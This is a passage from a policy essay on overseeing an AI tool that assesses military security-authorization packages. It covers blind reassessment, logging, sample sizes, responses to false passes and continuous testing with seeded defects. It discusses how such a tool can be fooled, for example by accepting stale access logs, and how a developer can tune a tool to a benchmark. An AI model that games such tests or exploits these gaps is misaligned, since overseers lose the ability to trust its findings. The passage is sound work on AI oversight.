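In a blind reassessment, a specialist uses the requirement and the evidence to reassess a random sample of real findings, without seeing the tool's or first assessor's conclusions. This can reveal types of errors that testers didn't think to plant. Most of the sample should come from "met" findings, especially on high-impact controls.

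Army Cyber Command has people check its AI agents' work every day. According to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026), the command retrains agents when necessary and gives them more independence as they prove reliable. In October, a person was still involved in all their work. These agents run and defend networks rather than assess packages, but an agency could expand an assessment tool's use just as gradually. The agency would still need the blind sample because of automation bias.

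Logs should let someone reconstruct each finding. They should record the model version and settings, the prompt, the text of the control, the vendor's files, the retrieved passages, the output and anything the assessor changed. *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, the 2024 guidance from the National Security Agency and its partners, recommends keeping models, configurations, data and tests under version control. An agency that rents access to a commercial model can't archive the model. Once the supplier retires it, nobody can rerun the assessment, and the stored inputs and outputs are the only evidence of what happened.

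This makes Gatekeeper's plan for private logs a concern. Chiulli's remarks don't make clear whether the Army will keep its own records. If only the vendor has the logs, a dishonest vendor controls the evidence of its own attack. The Army could keep a hash of each file and each answer, and require vendors to produce the originals on request. A hash is a short code that no longer matches if anyone alters the original.

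Vendors and assessors also need a way to report errors. An agency could encourage vendors to report false passes on their own products by promising that they can normally keep their authorization while they fix the flaw. Reporting an error should take an assessor no more effort than accepting the finding. If assessors report fewer errors while the tool misses as many seeded defects as before, they have probably stopped checking its findings.

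### How many findings to recheck

The formula used earlier for repeated attacks also gives the number of findings to recheck. If a share p of the tool's findings is wrong, a sample of independent findings has a 95 percent chance of including at least one error when its size is

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one error, the specialists need to recheck 59 findings if 5 percent are wrong, or 149 if 2 percent are wrong. These numbers assume that the specialists recognize every error in the sample. If they recognize only two in three, then at the 5 percent error rate they need to recheck 89 findings instead of 59.

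The six false passes in the 300-control package are only 2 percent of its findings but a fifth of its unmet controls. If specialists sample only the 249 "met" findings, the rate rises to 2.4 percent, and they need to check 123 for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one false pass. Testing this tool with 14 seeded defects gives the same chance. Seeded defects are more efficient because each one gives the tool an opportunity for a false pass, whereas most real controls are met. The live sample is still necessary to find the kinds of flaws that testers haven't imagined.

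If only 1 percent of findings were wrong, a sample of 59 would still include at least one error about 45 percent of the time, so a single error doesn't show that 5 percent of findings are wrong. Unless the error is serious in itself, the sensible response is to look for its cause and enlarge the sample.

Findings from one package aren't independent. With the within-package correlation of 0.3 assumed earlier and 100 packages a year, a sample worth 59 independent findings would take this long to collect:

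| Findings rechecked per package | Total findings | Packages | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59 | 59 | 7.1 months |
| 2 | 77 | 39 | 4.7 months |
| 10 | 219 | 22 | 2.6 months |

If the supplier replaces the model every three months, only the last plan produces a result while the model is still in use, and it requires almost four times as much rechecking as the first. An agency with few packages may never complete a sample for any one version. It would have to rely mainly on seeded defects, which the team can add as fast as it can write them.

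### Responding to a serious failure

Suppose an unannounced test on 1 June shows that the tool accepts old access logs as current. A vendor whose former employees can still log in might therefore pass. The tool last passed a test for this error on 1 March, and the agency has since authorized 25 systems with its help.

The agency first suspends reliance on the tool's "met" findings for access control. If it didn't know the cause of the error, it would suspend reliance on all of them. It also preserves the logs and tells the officials who signed the 25 authorizations, because they accepted a risk based on findings that may be false. The tool can keep running in shadow mode so the team can study the error.

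The team then searches the logs for the authorizations at risk. In 16 of the 25, the agency had pulled the access logs directly from the running system, but in the other 9 the finding depended on logs that the vendor supplied. The search has to go back at least to the last test that the tool passed, because the problem might have come from a new document in the retrieval store rather than the latest model update. It also has to include other organizations that reused the authorizations. There could be many of these for Gatekeeper, since Harper reports that Chiulli is trying to arrange such reuse with the other military departments.

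People reassess the 9 systems in order of risk. Four are open to the internet, so specialists check their current access logs the next day. The other 5 are on internal networks and follow within two weeks. The team then samples the remaining 16 systems in case the records of where their logs came from are wrong. For each faulty system, the official can add temporary protection, set a date for the repair or withdraw the authorization. If a vendor seems to have exploited the error deliberately, the team also checks that vendor's earlier packages.

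Meanwhile, the developer repairs the tool, perhaps by having ordinary software compare the dates. The agency relies on the tool again only after it passes a retest that includes new variations and the whole test suite. The failed case is also added to the suite.

Suspending the tool is practical only if people can take over its work. An agency that has cut its assessors because the tool was doing their job will face a growing backlog and pressure to turn the tool back on. Regular blind reassessments keep some people in practice. An agency could also rehearse a suspension once a year as part of incident response testing, which the Pentagon's guide lists among the controls for AI models in use.

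### The costs and dangers of continuous testing

More frequent tests cost more but shorten the list of authorizations to revisit. Suppose the tool handles 100 packages a year and each unannounced test has an even chance of exposing a particular fault. With tests on random dates, about one a month, the fault would last two months on average and affect about 17 packages. With about one test a week, it would last two weeks on average and affect about 4. The additional tests are worthwhile if they cost less than reassessing 13 more packages plus the harm that 13 more faulty authorizations could do.

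The Pentagon may lack the people for such a schedule. According to War on the Rocks, Hegseth cut the staff of its operational test office roughly in half in May 2025, and the office has since dropped nearly 100 programs from its oversight list. The Pentagon relies instead on benchmarks that vendors provide. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* proposes that the Pentagon run its own benchmarks after buying a system, including measures of how well people and AI work together. Programs with similar assessment tools could share a set of benchmarks and split the cost.

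Developers would also become familiar with a shared suite sooner. Schwartz and colleagues warn that developers who optimize for a benchmark can raise the score while making the tool perform worse in real use. The agency can let the developer see half the cases, hide the rest and replace a quarter of the hidden ones every three months. If the tool catches 57 of 60 old defects but 48 of 60 new ones, the developer may have tuned it to the suite. But the new defects may just be harder, so the team should also test an earlier version of the tool on them.

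Continuous testing also produces more exploits and lists of unmet controls that the agency has to protect. Removing the obvious secrets may not be enough. In MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*, Garrett Lee of Broadcom warns that AI can combine separately protected data into an assessment of weaknesses that none of the sources contained.

To trace false passes, an agency needs only a central index of the controls each model version reported as met in each package. The vendors' files and the exploits can stay in their separate stores. Although the index lists no known weaknesses, anyone who learns that a certain version wrongly passed access controls can use it to find the systems likely to have the flaw. The agency should restrict access to the index as well, and let only the people handling a failure see it together with the details of the fault.
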